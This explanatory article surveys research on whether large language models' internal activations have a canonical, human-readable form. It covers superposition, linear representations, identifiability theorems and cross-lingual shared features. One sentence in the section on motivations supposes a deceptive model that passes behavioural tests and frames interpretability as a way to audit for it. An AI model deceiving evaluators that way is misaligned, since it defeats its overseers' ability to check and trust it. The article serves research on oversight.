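# Canonical forms for the internal states of large language models

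## What is a canonical form for a model's internal state?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers that encode what it has extracted from the text so far, such as that the passage is in French or that it concerns Einstein. These numbers are the model's internal state. Anyone with access to the model can print them, but nobody can understand them just by reading them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the numbers produce the model's behaviour. Many of them have hoped to find a *canonical form* of the internal state, which would be a standard way of writing the numbers down that is determined by the model itself and that a person can understand.

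### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in a learned table. Each vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, and thousands in larger models.

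The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. *Attention* moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from the vector at "cat" earlier in the sentence. The *multi-layer perceptron*, or MLP, works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to every resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

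$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling operation. The running vector $h$ at each position is the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that the layers have added so far. An *activation* is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position.

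After the last layer the model turns the vector back into a prediction. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has an *unembedding* vector $\gamma(y)$, and the model scores each token by multiplying $\gamma(y)$ with the final activation, entry by entry, and adding up the products. A function called softmax converts scores into probabilities. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the text $x$,

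$$\Pr(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)\right).$$

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" only three tokens were possible, with scores of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "the". The exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so "Paris" gets a probability of 84%, "Lyon" 11% and "the" 4%. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again.

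### What "canonical" asks for

The fractions 2/4 and 3/6 are the same number written in different ways. Dividing the top and bottom of each by their greatest common factor gives 1/2, and every positive fraction has exactly one such lowest form. We can therefore check whether two fractions are equal by reducing both. For example, 34/51 equals 10/15 because both reduce to 2/3.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units for a language model as one that is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set, complete means that it includes everything needed to explain the model, and atomic means that its units cannot be divided into smaller ones. The paper illustrates atomicity with a network that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Six units, one for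 each colour and one for each shape, can describe every figure using two units at a time, such as "blue" and "square". Nine units, one for each combination, can also describe every figure, using only one unit each time. These nine units are not atomic, though, because "blue square" can be divided into "blue" and "square".

The analogy with fractions involves two requirements that discussions often confuse. The first concerns the model: the same content must always produce the same internal state. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie" state the same fact, but a model may or may not have the same activation after reading each. The second concerns the method of description: the same state must always receive the same description. A calculator that stores 2/4 as the pair (2, 4) and 3/6 as the pair (3, 6) fails the first requirement, and even a perfectly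 consistent way of printing its memory would show one number in two forms. Leask and colleagues' definition covers only the second requirement and does not require paraphrases to share units.

Whether two internal states count as the same depends on which differences we choose to ignore. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone making a claim about a representation must specify which changes affect only its description. For example, if someone rotates every vector in the residual stream and adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate, the numbers in the vectors change but the model's outputs do not. Most people would call this the same state in different coordinates, in which case a canonical form should ignore the rotation.

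The last two requirements are practical. A person must be able to read the description, and editing it must change the model in the intended way. Neither follows from the formal properties. A decomposition could be unique, complete and atomic but use units that no human language has words for. Success at reading also doesn't guarantee success at editing. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to cases in which a simple classifier reads a property from activations with high accuracy, but pushing the activations along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

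| Test | A description passes if | A description fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | the model alone fixes it, up to stated harmless changes | two analysts using the same method get different units |
| Complete | it accounts for everything in the activation that affects the output | a leftover that no unit covers changes the answer |
| Atomic | no unit has smaller meaningful parts | "blue square" stands in for "blue" and "square" |
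| Readable | a person can say what each unit means and predict when it appears | the label fits only the examples that suggested it |
| Editable | a change to the description, carried back into the activation, has the effect that the words imply | replacing "Paris" with "Rome" does nothing, or disturbs unrelated answers |

### Neurons, the first candidate

The obvious unit, already present in the architecture, is the *neuron*. In a transformer, a neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP, just after the nonlinear function. Because the function acts on each number separately, the architecture gives these coordinates a special status, which researchers call a privileged basis. How strongly the axes stand out in trained models has to be measured. The residual stream has no such function acting on it, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word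 "neuron" only where there is one.

A list of an MLP's neuron activations would come close to a canonical form if each neuron responded to one thing. The list is complete for that MLP, since the MLP's output depends on nothing else, and the analyst makes no choices in drawing it up. But it fails the remaining tests. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. A reader can't tell from a high activation which of the four is present, and someone who lowers the activation to suppress Korean may also disrupt the citations. Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons in the models they studied did correspond to one clean property, but such neurons seemed rare in large language models.

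Neurons that appear to have a single clear meaning also deserve some suspicion. The usual way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs on which it is most active and look for what they share. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried this in 2021 on coordinates of the final-layer sentence vectors of BERT, an earlier language model, with random directions in the same space as a control. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators found a pattern in 80% of the example sets for the coordinates and 82% of those for the random directions, against 14% for sentences picked at random. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions from three collections of text. A plausible label for the original examples is therefore weak evidence, and the test of readability needs fresh ones.

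### Concepts as directions

If the axes are the wrong place to look, other directions may be the right one. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. A concept here is a property that a person can recognise and name. Under the strong version every concept has its own direction, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

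$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\varphi_i,$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly the text $x$ expresses it. The weak version claims this for some concepts only.

The linear representation hypothesis, that models store concepts as directions, goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though a fixed step led from male to female. This pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current popularity and argued for why we should expect it. A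 neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a concept stored as a direction in a single step, whereas a concept stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract.

The strong version looks false as stated, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version has plenty of support but, as Lee and colleagues complain, it is very hard to refute, because a failure for one concept in one model doesn't show that it fails for others. They add that two much-cited theoretical results in its favour start from the softmax formula, so they cover only the last layer, where the unembedding is applied.

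"Direction" also has more than one meaning in this literature. Yao and colleagues distinguish a direction $v$ added to an activation from a direction $w$ used to measure it. Both are lists of numbers of the same length. But if an invertible matrix $A$ changes the coordinates, $v$ becomes $Av$ while $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, so even if the two are equal in one coordinate system, they generally differ in another. Reading a concept and editing it can therefore require different vectors.

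### Superposition

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. *Superposition* is the proposed way out: the model gives concepts directions that overlap, and tolerates some interference. The smallest instructive case has three concepts in a plane. Shi and colleagues work through it with three arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another:

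$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

In this example, the arrows stand for "French", "Einstein" and "cookery", and each concept has a strength that is never negative. The network stores a text by multiplying each arrow by its strength and adding the results. To read a concept back, it measures the activation along that concept's arrow and replaces any negative result with zero.

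| Strengths stored | Activation | Strengths read back |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one concept is present, it is recovered exactly, because the readings along the other two arrows are −1 each and the zeroing step removes them. When two are present, the readings shrink, and the weaker concept can be lost. When all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty text, so no method could distinguish the two from the activation. If the horizontal coordinate is treated as a neuron, it responds to all three concepts, which is a small example of polysemanticity.

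In this example, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so (3, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 0) describe the same state. We can get a canonical form by subtracting the smallest strength from all three, much as one cancels a common factor from a fraction. Every point in the plane then has exactly one description, with at most two concepts active. But if the text contained all three concepts at strengths 3, 2 and 1, the canonical description (2, 1, 0) would be wrong about it.

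Superposition is therefore useful when concepts seldom occur together, a condition researchers call sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. High-dimensional spaces have room for far more concepts because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives exponential capacity even when a linear readout must be able to recover each concept.

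The number of dimensions needed to recover concepts depends on the reading method. If at most $k$ of $d$ concepts are active at once, then according to Shi and colleagues a single linear readout works with on the order of $k^2 \log d$ dimensions, for a fixed error. A procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation works with roughly $k\log(d/k)$. A linear test can therefore miss a concept that another method could recover.

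None of this proves that superposition is why neurons in large models are polysemantic. If two concepts each lie along a different neuron's axis and both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both concepts, even though the directions are still perpendicular. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained language model, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis.

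### Why people want such a form, and why some doubt it exists

Much of the demand comes from AI safety. Tests of behaviour can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot rule one out, and a deceptive model could pass them. An auditor with a readable description of the internal state could look for the capability or the deception itself. This use depends heavily on completeness, because failing to find a "deception" unit is weak evidence if the description omits part of the state. People also want to correct what a model has stored, such as an outdated fact, without retraining it. This requires units that are editable and fairly close to atomic, or changing one fact will change others. A third use is to check whether the reasoning that a model writes out matches the computation behind its answer.

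Leask and colleagues, whose own experiments counted against one popular method of finding units, say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. Joshi and colleagues are sceptical for a more general reason. They argue that evidence about a model narrows the possible explanations to a class that fit it equally well, and that the size of this class depends on what the investigator can do. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Barez and colleagues worry that some of a model's concepts may have no natural description in human terms, which would make part of a complete form unreadable.

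Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a theorem that supports the other side. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list, that the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable, and that inputs exist for every combination of $K$ concepts, with strengths that vary freely. Under these assumptions, no other list can describe all the activations with fewer active directions per input, and any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many. Peng and colleagues concede that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the premise. The requirement about combinations is also demanding. The coloured shapes don't meet it, because no figure is both red and blue, so the theorem does not rule out the list of nine.

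## How far does a model's behaviour determine its internal representation?

Two language models that give the same probability to every next token after every text can still have different activations. How much the activations can differ limits what any canonical form based on behaviour could look like. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data leave only one possible value for it. The weights of a neural network are never identifiable, because swapping two neurons together with all their connections gives different weights that compute the same function. For activations, researchers therefore settle for showing that behaviour determines them up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as a rotation of the whole space.

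### Different numbers, same output

Most of the theorems concern the final activation. Researchers in this area write $f(x)$ for it and $g(y)$ for the unembedding of the token $y$, so the softmax formula becomes

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\left(f(x)\cdot g(y)\right).$$

The model's output depends on the activation $f(x)$ and the unembedding $g(y)$ only through their dot product. If $f(x) = (1, 2)$ and $g(y) = (3, 1)$, the score is $1\times3 + 2\times1 = 5$. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the second, and do the opposite to every unembedding. The activation becomes $(2, 1)$ and the unembedding becomes $(1.5, 2)$, but the score is still $2\times1.5 + 1\times2 = 5$. Every other score is also unchanged, so the two models behave identically even though their activations differ.

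The geometry is different, though. In the first model, the states $(1, 2)$ and $(2, -1)$ are at right angles. The corresponding states in the second model, $(2, 1)$ and $(4, -0.5)$, are about 34° apart. An analyst who takes a right angle to mean that two texts have nothing in common would conclude this from the first model but not from the second, even though the models behave identically.

Any invertible matrix $A$ would work as well as this stretch, provided that $f$ becomes $Af$ and $g$ becomes $A^{-\top}g$. Yao and colleagues gave the same two rules for adding and measuring directions.

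### The last layer is fixed up to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one condition such linear changes are the only ones possible. Their proof is short. For two tokens $a$ and $b$, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{p(b\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\left(g(a)-g(b)\right).$$

The left side depends only on behaviour, so it is the same in both models. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one linear equation for $f(x)$. If the activation has $M$ entries, $M$ independent equations determine $f(x)$.

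Return to the prompt "The capital of France is", with scores of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "the". Suppose that in the first model the unembedding of "Paris" differs from that of "the" by $(1, 1)$, and that of "Lyon" by $(1, 0)$. The only activation that gives 3 with the first difference and 1 with the second is $(1, 2)$. In the stretched model the differences are $(0.5, 2)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, and the only solution is $(2, 1)$. If the matrices $L$ and $L'$ hold the two models' differences as columns, then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and so

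$$f'(x) = \left(L'^\top\right)^{-1}L^\top f(x).$$

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on the text, so the same linear map takes every activation of the first model to the matching activation of the second.

The condition is that these matrices have inverses, which requires at least $M+1$ tokens whose $M$ differences are linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues call this *diversity*. Without it, the result fails. If both differences in the example pointed along $(1, 1)$, the output would depend only on the sum of the two coordinates, so $(1, 2)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(10, -7)$ would all give the same output. A second model could then shift each state by any amount along $(1, -1)$ and still match the first model's outputs. Real language models probably satisfy the condition at the last layer, since GPT-2 Small, for example, has about 50,000 tokens for its 768 dimensions, and random initial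 weights violate the condition with probability zero.

An invertible linear map keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, and whatever a linear probe could read before the map, another linear probe can read afterwards. The map can change lengths, angles and the coordinate axes. Models with the same behaviour can therefore all represent French as a direction but differ in whether that direction is perpendicular to the one for Einstein.

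Roeder and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice by running about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. They compared the activations with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors agree best and scores the agreement from 0 to 1. The last layers agreed much better than three earlier layers did. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not apply to any of these pairs of models, because the four models make different predictions and have activations of different lengths.

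### Models of different width

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) deals with the second problem and also drops the diversity condition. It starts from the fact that part of an activation may have no effect on the scores. Suppose a model has three-dimensional final activations and its unembedding differences all have a zero in third place. The third coordinate could hold the year the text was written, or random noise, without changing the output. A two-dimensional model could produce exactly the same output.

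Marconato and colleagues project the activations and the unembedding differences onto the parts that contribute to their product, and call the number of remaining dimensions the *effective complexity*. They prove that two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps connect their projected parts. Models with the same behaviour therefore have the same effective complexity, even if their widths differ.

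This lets them work out which linear properties all equivalent models must share. Their main case is a question appended to a text, such as "All roads lead to Rome" followed by "What is the written language?" A model represents the question linearly if one matrix $A_q$ and one vector $a_q$ turn the state before the question into the state after it,

$$f(\text{text} + \text{question}) = A_q\, f(\text{text}) + a_q,$$

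for every text, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. If one model has this property, and the directions involved lie in the part that affects the output, then every model with the same next-token distribution has it. If one such model lacks it, they all do. The same goes for a probe that reads from the text alone how likely the model would be to answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?"

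Parallel steps between words are more fragile. The step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest", within the part that affects the output, exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid s)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid s)}$$

for every text $s$, with the same nonzero $\beta$ throughout. One could test this without opening the model, which is why equivalent models have to agree on it. Outside that part the two steps may point anywhere. Exact proportionality over all texts is also a lot to expect of a trained model, so the parallels that researchers find are presumably approximate, and the theorem covers only exact ones.

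Researchers usually find parallel steps by plotting whole vectors along their directions of greatest variation. Marconato and colleagues find it puzzling that the parallels are visible in these plots, because the theorem allows large distortions in the part of each vector that doesn't affect the output, and these would dominate the plots. Equal behaviour alone therefore doesn't explain the parallels. Either the diversity condition holds in the models people train, which leaves no unused part, or something about the architecture or training makes tidy representations more likely.

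### Do final activations encode hidden concepts?

None of this shows that a model has any linear concepts to share. For that, one needs assumptions about the text it learned from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts $c$ generate both the text $x$ and its next token $y$:

$$p(x, y) = \sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c).$$

With two concepts, language (English or French) and topic (sport or politics), there are four combinations $c_1, \dots, c_4$. After reading $x$, an ideal reader would give each combination a probability $p(c_i \mid x)$, called its posterior. Liu and colleagues prove that, with $\ell$ possible combinations,

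$$f(x) \approx A\begin{pmatrix}\log p(c_1\mid x)\\ \vdots\\ \log p(c_\ell\mid x)\end{pmatrix} + b,$$

where the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every text. The final activation would then be a linear summary of what the text reveals about its hidden causes, and this would help to explain why linear probes and steering (adding a concept's direction to an activation) work as often as they do.

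Like the results above, the theorem requires the diversity condition, unlimited data and perfect training. It also assumes that each concept takes a finite number of values. This fits concepts such as language and tense, and is a tolerable approximation for matters of degree, such as formality. Its other assumptions are harder to accept for real text.

The theorem requires that the text and the next token together almost determine the value of every concept. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the best guess about the concepts is wrong, the theorem holds exactly at $\varepsilon = 0$ and approximately as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. But a text such as "I went to" doesn't determine the topic, the mood or the writer's purpose, and adding the next word rarely does. Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent may never show in a sentence.

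The approximate version also needs a set of reference tokens, one more than the number of dimensions, that barely change the odds on any concept. Exchanging one for another must shift the total probability over concepts by much less than $1/|\log\varepsilon|$ and, once the text is known, must hardly change any log-posterior. "The" and "of" might meet these conditions, but "bonjour" makes French nearly certain, and replacing "superb" with "dull" after "The film was" reverses the sentiment. GPT-2 Small would need 769 such uninformative tokens, and their unembeddings must still be diverse. Liu and colleagues also build $A$ from the same differences in concept probabilities that this condition forces towards zero, so an error that is small in absolute terms may not be small relative to those differences.

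Even if every assumption held, the theorem would not supply a list of concepts. The column of log-posteriors has one entry per combination of concept values, so twenty yes-or-no concepts give more than a million entries, which $A$ compresses into perhaps a few thousand numbers. In general, this compression can't be reversed. For the coloured shapes of Leask and colleagues, the column has the same nine entries whether they are described as combinations of three colours and three shapes or as nine indivisible coloured shapes, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either description.

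### When two models are only nearly equal

No two separately trained models have the same output distribution, so it matters whether models that behave almost identically also have nearly equivalent activations. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's. Training on text amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the text's distribution and the model's.

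Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models' output distributions can be very small even when no linear map relates their activations. In the first model of their construction, the unembeddings have equal length but point in different directions, and each text's activation lies closest to the unembedding of its most likely token. The second model has the tokens shuffled among these directions and the activations moved along with them. Each text keeps the same most likely token, but each token has different neighbours, and for some shuffles no linear map relates the two sets of activations. As the unembeddings get longer, the most likely token takes nearly all the probability, so differences over the other tokens add little to the KL divergence. In a simulation with lengths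 from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the activations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear match.

Two models can give nearly the same probabilities even when their scores for an unlikely token differ greatly. For example, if "Paris" and "cheese" are the only tokens, and one model scores "cheese" 10 points below "Paris" while another scores it 20 points below, the probabilities of "cheese" are about 0.00005 and 0.000000002. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0004, although the score gaps differ by 10. The scores constrain the activations, so much of the evidence about a model's geometry is in the scores of tokens that it will almost never produce.

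The shuffling also occurs without anyone designing it. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained image classifiers with two-dimensional activations. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one run and between cars and horses in another. The two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between their activations was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they were not near-copies of each other despite their similar losses.

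A stricter measure restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the scores themselves, after shifting them to average zero for each text, and take the root mean square difference. They prove that if this *logit distance* is small enough, the activations are close to a linear match. The KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some floor $\tau$:

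$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million, which makes the bound useless in practice for language models.

The 2026 experiments also tested *distillation*, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher classified synthetic bird pictures into 33 classes with 91% accuracy, and a linear probe on its ten-dimensional activations identified one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour, with 92% accuracy. A student trained to minimise the KL divergence was a good copy by the ordinary standard, with 93% accuracy on the classes, but it lost nearly everything that the probe could find, with 6% accuracy on the attributes, where guessing would give 3%. A student trained on differences in scores reached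 92% on the classes and 75% on the attributes. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet run the comparison on language models, whose activations have far more dimensions.

Trained networks often have more similar internal representations than these theorems require. In the 2025 experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar activations. Roeder and colleagues had earlier found the same effect in image models as model and dataset size increased. The training process may explain this similarity, but the theorems consider only the finished model.

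### What stays free in the middle layers

Interpretability researchers mostly study middle layers, where behaviour constrains the representation less. The formula above does not apply there, because several nonlinear layers separate the activation from the scores. In principle, one model could store a quantity $t$ where another stores $t^3$ and takes the cube root later. Their outputs would be identical, but the values 1, 2 and 3 in the first model would be 1, 8 and 27 in the second, so no linear map relates the two.

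A model's behaviour doesn't even determine how many neurons it has. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), which examines how much of a network one can reconstruct from its outputs, gives the example of adding two neurons with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. Their contributions to the residual stream cancel, so a layer of 32 neurons can grow to 34 without changing any output. If the new neurons happened to respond to cookery, a probe on that layer could detect cookery in them, although the pair has no influence on anything the model writes.

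One can limit this freedom by assuming that the later layers are well behaved. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, suppose that behaviour fixes the outputs and that the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. Two equally optimal models then have middle-layer activations that match up to a rigid map (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error proportional to

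$$\sqrt{2L+L^2}.$$

If the later layers preserve distances perfectly, $L$ is zero and so is the error. A distortion of only 1% makes the square root 0.14, and a distortion by a factor of two makes it 1.7. Nelson and colleagues concede that $L$ is hard to measure. It is probably also large in a language model, because the later layers presumably bring together the states of very different texts with the same likely next token.

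Nelson and colleagues' experiment on language models tests the older linear result instead. They compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small open model, that differed only in their random seed. The average mismatch between the two runs' activations was 13% of the diameter (the distance between the two activations farthest apart) after the best linear map, and 15% after the best rigid map. They call the linear alignment excellent, but a mismatch of 13% of the diameter could still obscure finer distinctions between states.

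### From a space to a list of parts

How much of a description can be canonical depends on which changes remain free.

| Changes that remain free | What equivalent models share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| any invertible map | which texts have the same state | whether a concept lies along a straight line |
| invertible linear maps | parallel lines, and what linear probes can read | lengths, angles and axes |
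| rotations, reflections and shifts | distances between states as well | the axes |
| reordering and sign flips | the axes as well | the order of the list, and which end counts as positive |

If two models give exactly the same output probabilities for every input, their last-layer representations are equal up to an invertible linear map, provided the diversity condition holds (roughly, that the representations and output vectors vary in every direction). Such a map can mix the axes, so equal behaviour doesn't divide the representation into separate parts that a person could name. That requires a further rule to choose the axes.

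One candidate is independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the activations vary as independently as possible. Nelson and colleagues applied it separately to the two Pythia runs and matched the resulting axes. This closed 25% of the gap between reordering the original coordinates and using the best rigid map. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, on four known concepts. The autoencoders recovered the concepts only up to a linear map, not one by one.

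Nelson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identifiability. Representations are *statistically* identifiable if every training run gives the same ones, and *structurally* identifiable if they match the factors that produced the data. Statistical identifiability does not guarantee structural identifiability, because a rule could pick the same axes every time even if they correspond to no concept.

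A unique description of the state is easy to get at the last layer. In the example with "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", the first model's state was $(1, 2)$ and the second's was $(2, 1)$, but the log-ratios against "the" were $(3, 1)$ in both. These log-ratios could serve as the standard way of writing the state, and using the scores for the whole vocabulary, shifted to average zero, would remove the choice of reference tokens. That description is unique and fully determines the next-token probabilities. But it is only the model's output on a logarithmic scale, so it has entries for tokens such as "Paris" and none for concepts such as "the writer is asking about geography".

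## Do different wordings, languages and models share one representation?

Behaviour alone doesn't determine a model's internal representation, so only experiments can show how far internal states agree. The easiest comparison is between two texts in one model, because all activations at a given layer use the same coordinates.

### Paraphrases in one model

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) took sentences and their paraphrases, like "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", and ran them through DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. For each original sentence, they found the nearest neighbour among the other originals, then checked whether the paraphrases of those two sentences were also close neighbours. Their score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always coincide and 0 if the two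 sets are unrelated. The score was low in the early layers, presumably because the words differ, and high from the central layers until the last one, where it fell.

The score depends only on which sentences are near which. Moving every paraphrase by the same amount would not change it, so a high score doesn't mean that the two sentences reach the same state. The activations also keep much of the wording. When Acevedo and colleagues compared the final tokens in order, pairs with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", scored above 0.7 at every layer. The central layers therefore hold both a sentence's meaning and its structure, and paraphrases share only part of their state.

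To isolate the shared part, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the activations of each sentence's translations into six languages, on the idea that the meaning survives averaging while the wording cancels out. They then removed from the sentence's activation $X$ its component along this average $T$:

$$X' = X - \frac{X\cdot T}{|T|^2}\,T.$$

If $X = (3, 4)$ and $T = (2, 0)$, for example, $X'$ is $(0, 4)$. This step sharply lowered the paraphrase score in the central layers but hardly changed the grammar score. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence lowered the paraphrase score less. Grammar was harder to separate, because removing the average of sentences with the same grammatical pattern also weakened the meaning signal. An average over rewordings is thus a rough description that ignores wording, but computing it requires the rewordings.

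### Translations and shared features

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that the middle layers bring different languages, code and images into one shared space. They ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models. Translations had more similar activations than mismatched sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. This is weak evidence for a shared space, since a translation can be closer than an unrelated sentence and still be far away. They found stronger evidence by using English to change the shared space, which had the expected effects on the output for other kinds of input.

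The shared space can be closer to one language than to others. Wu and colleagues scored the middle-layer activations of Llama-3, a model trained mostly on English, against its output vocabulary while it processed Chinese text. From about layer 17 to 31, the English translation of the next word scored higher than the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, English text produced middle-layer states closer to Chinese words than to English ones. BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix, showed no dominant language, although translations still had similar activations. If these models have a common form for meaning, its relation to the vocabulary depends on the languages each model was trained on.

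Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison. Each direction an autoencoder learns is called a *dictionary feature*, and researchers can count how many features are active for both a text and its translation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that English, French and Chinese share some features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers also tested whether these features affect the output. When a prompt asked for the opposite of "small", they suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the language of the prompt, though the researchers had to add the synonym features at six times their normal strength.

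In preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that different languages share more active features as a passage gets longer. To check whether this was only because longer passages accumulate irrelevant active features, they compared the first and last sentences of English and French paragraphs. Last sentences shared more features than first sentences when the paragraphs matched, but fewer when they were unrelated. This suggests that the growing overlap reflects meaning built up from the context. Two translations may therefore have quite different states at the start and more similar ones later.

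### Units that follow the script

Hindi speakers often write their language in Latin letters, which changes the script but not the words. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used this to test what language-specific units respond to. These units are neurons and dictionary features that are active mainly for one language. They identified one set of units using text in its native script and another using a romanised version, then measured overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

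In Llama-3.2-1B the overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Shuffling the words in each sentence reduced the overlap much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the overlap with the original often stayed above 0.7. Larger models showed the same pattern even though they could translate romanised text fairly well, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the result.

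Verma and colleagues call the lists for the two scripts nearly disjoint, which slightly overstates the difference at the upper end of the overlap range. Two lists of 100 units with an overlap of 0.3 share 46 units. The researchers' selection method also leaves out units that are active in every language, the units a shared representation of meaning would use. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the work on shared features, and Verma and colleagues accept that language-neutral components exist alongside script-specific ones.

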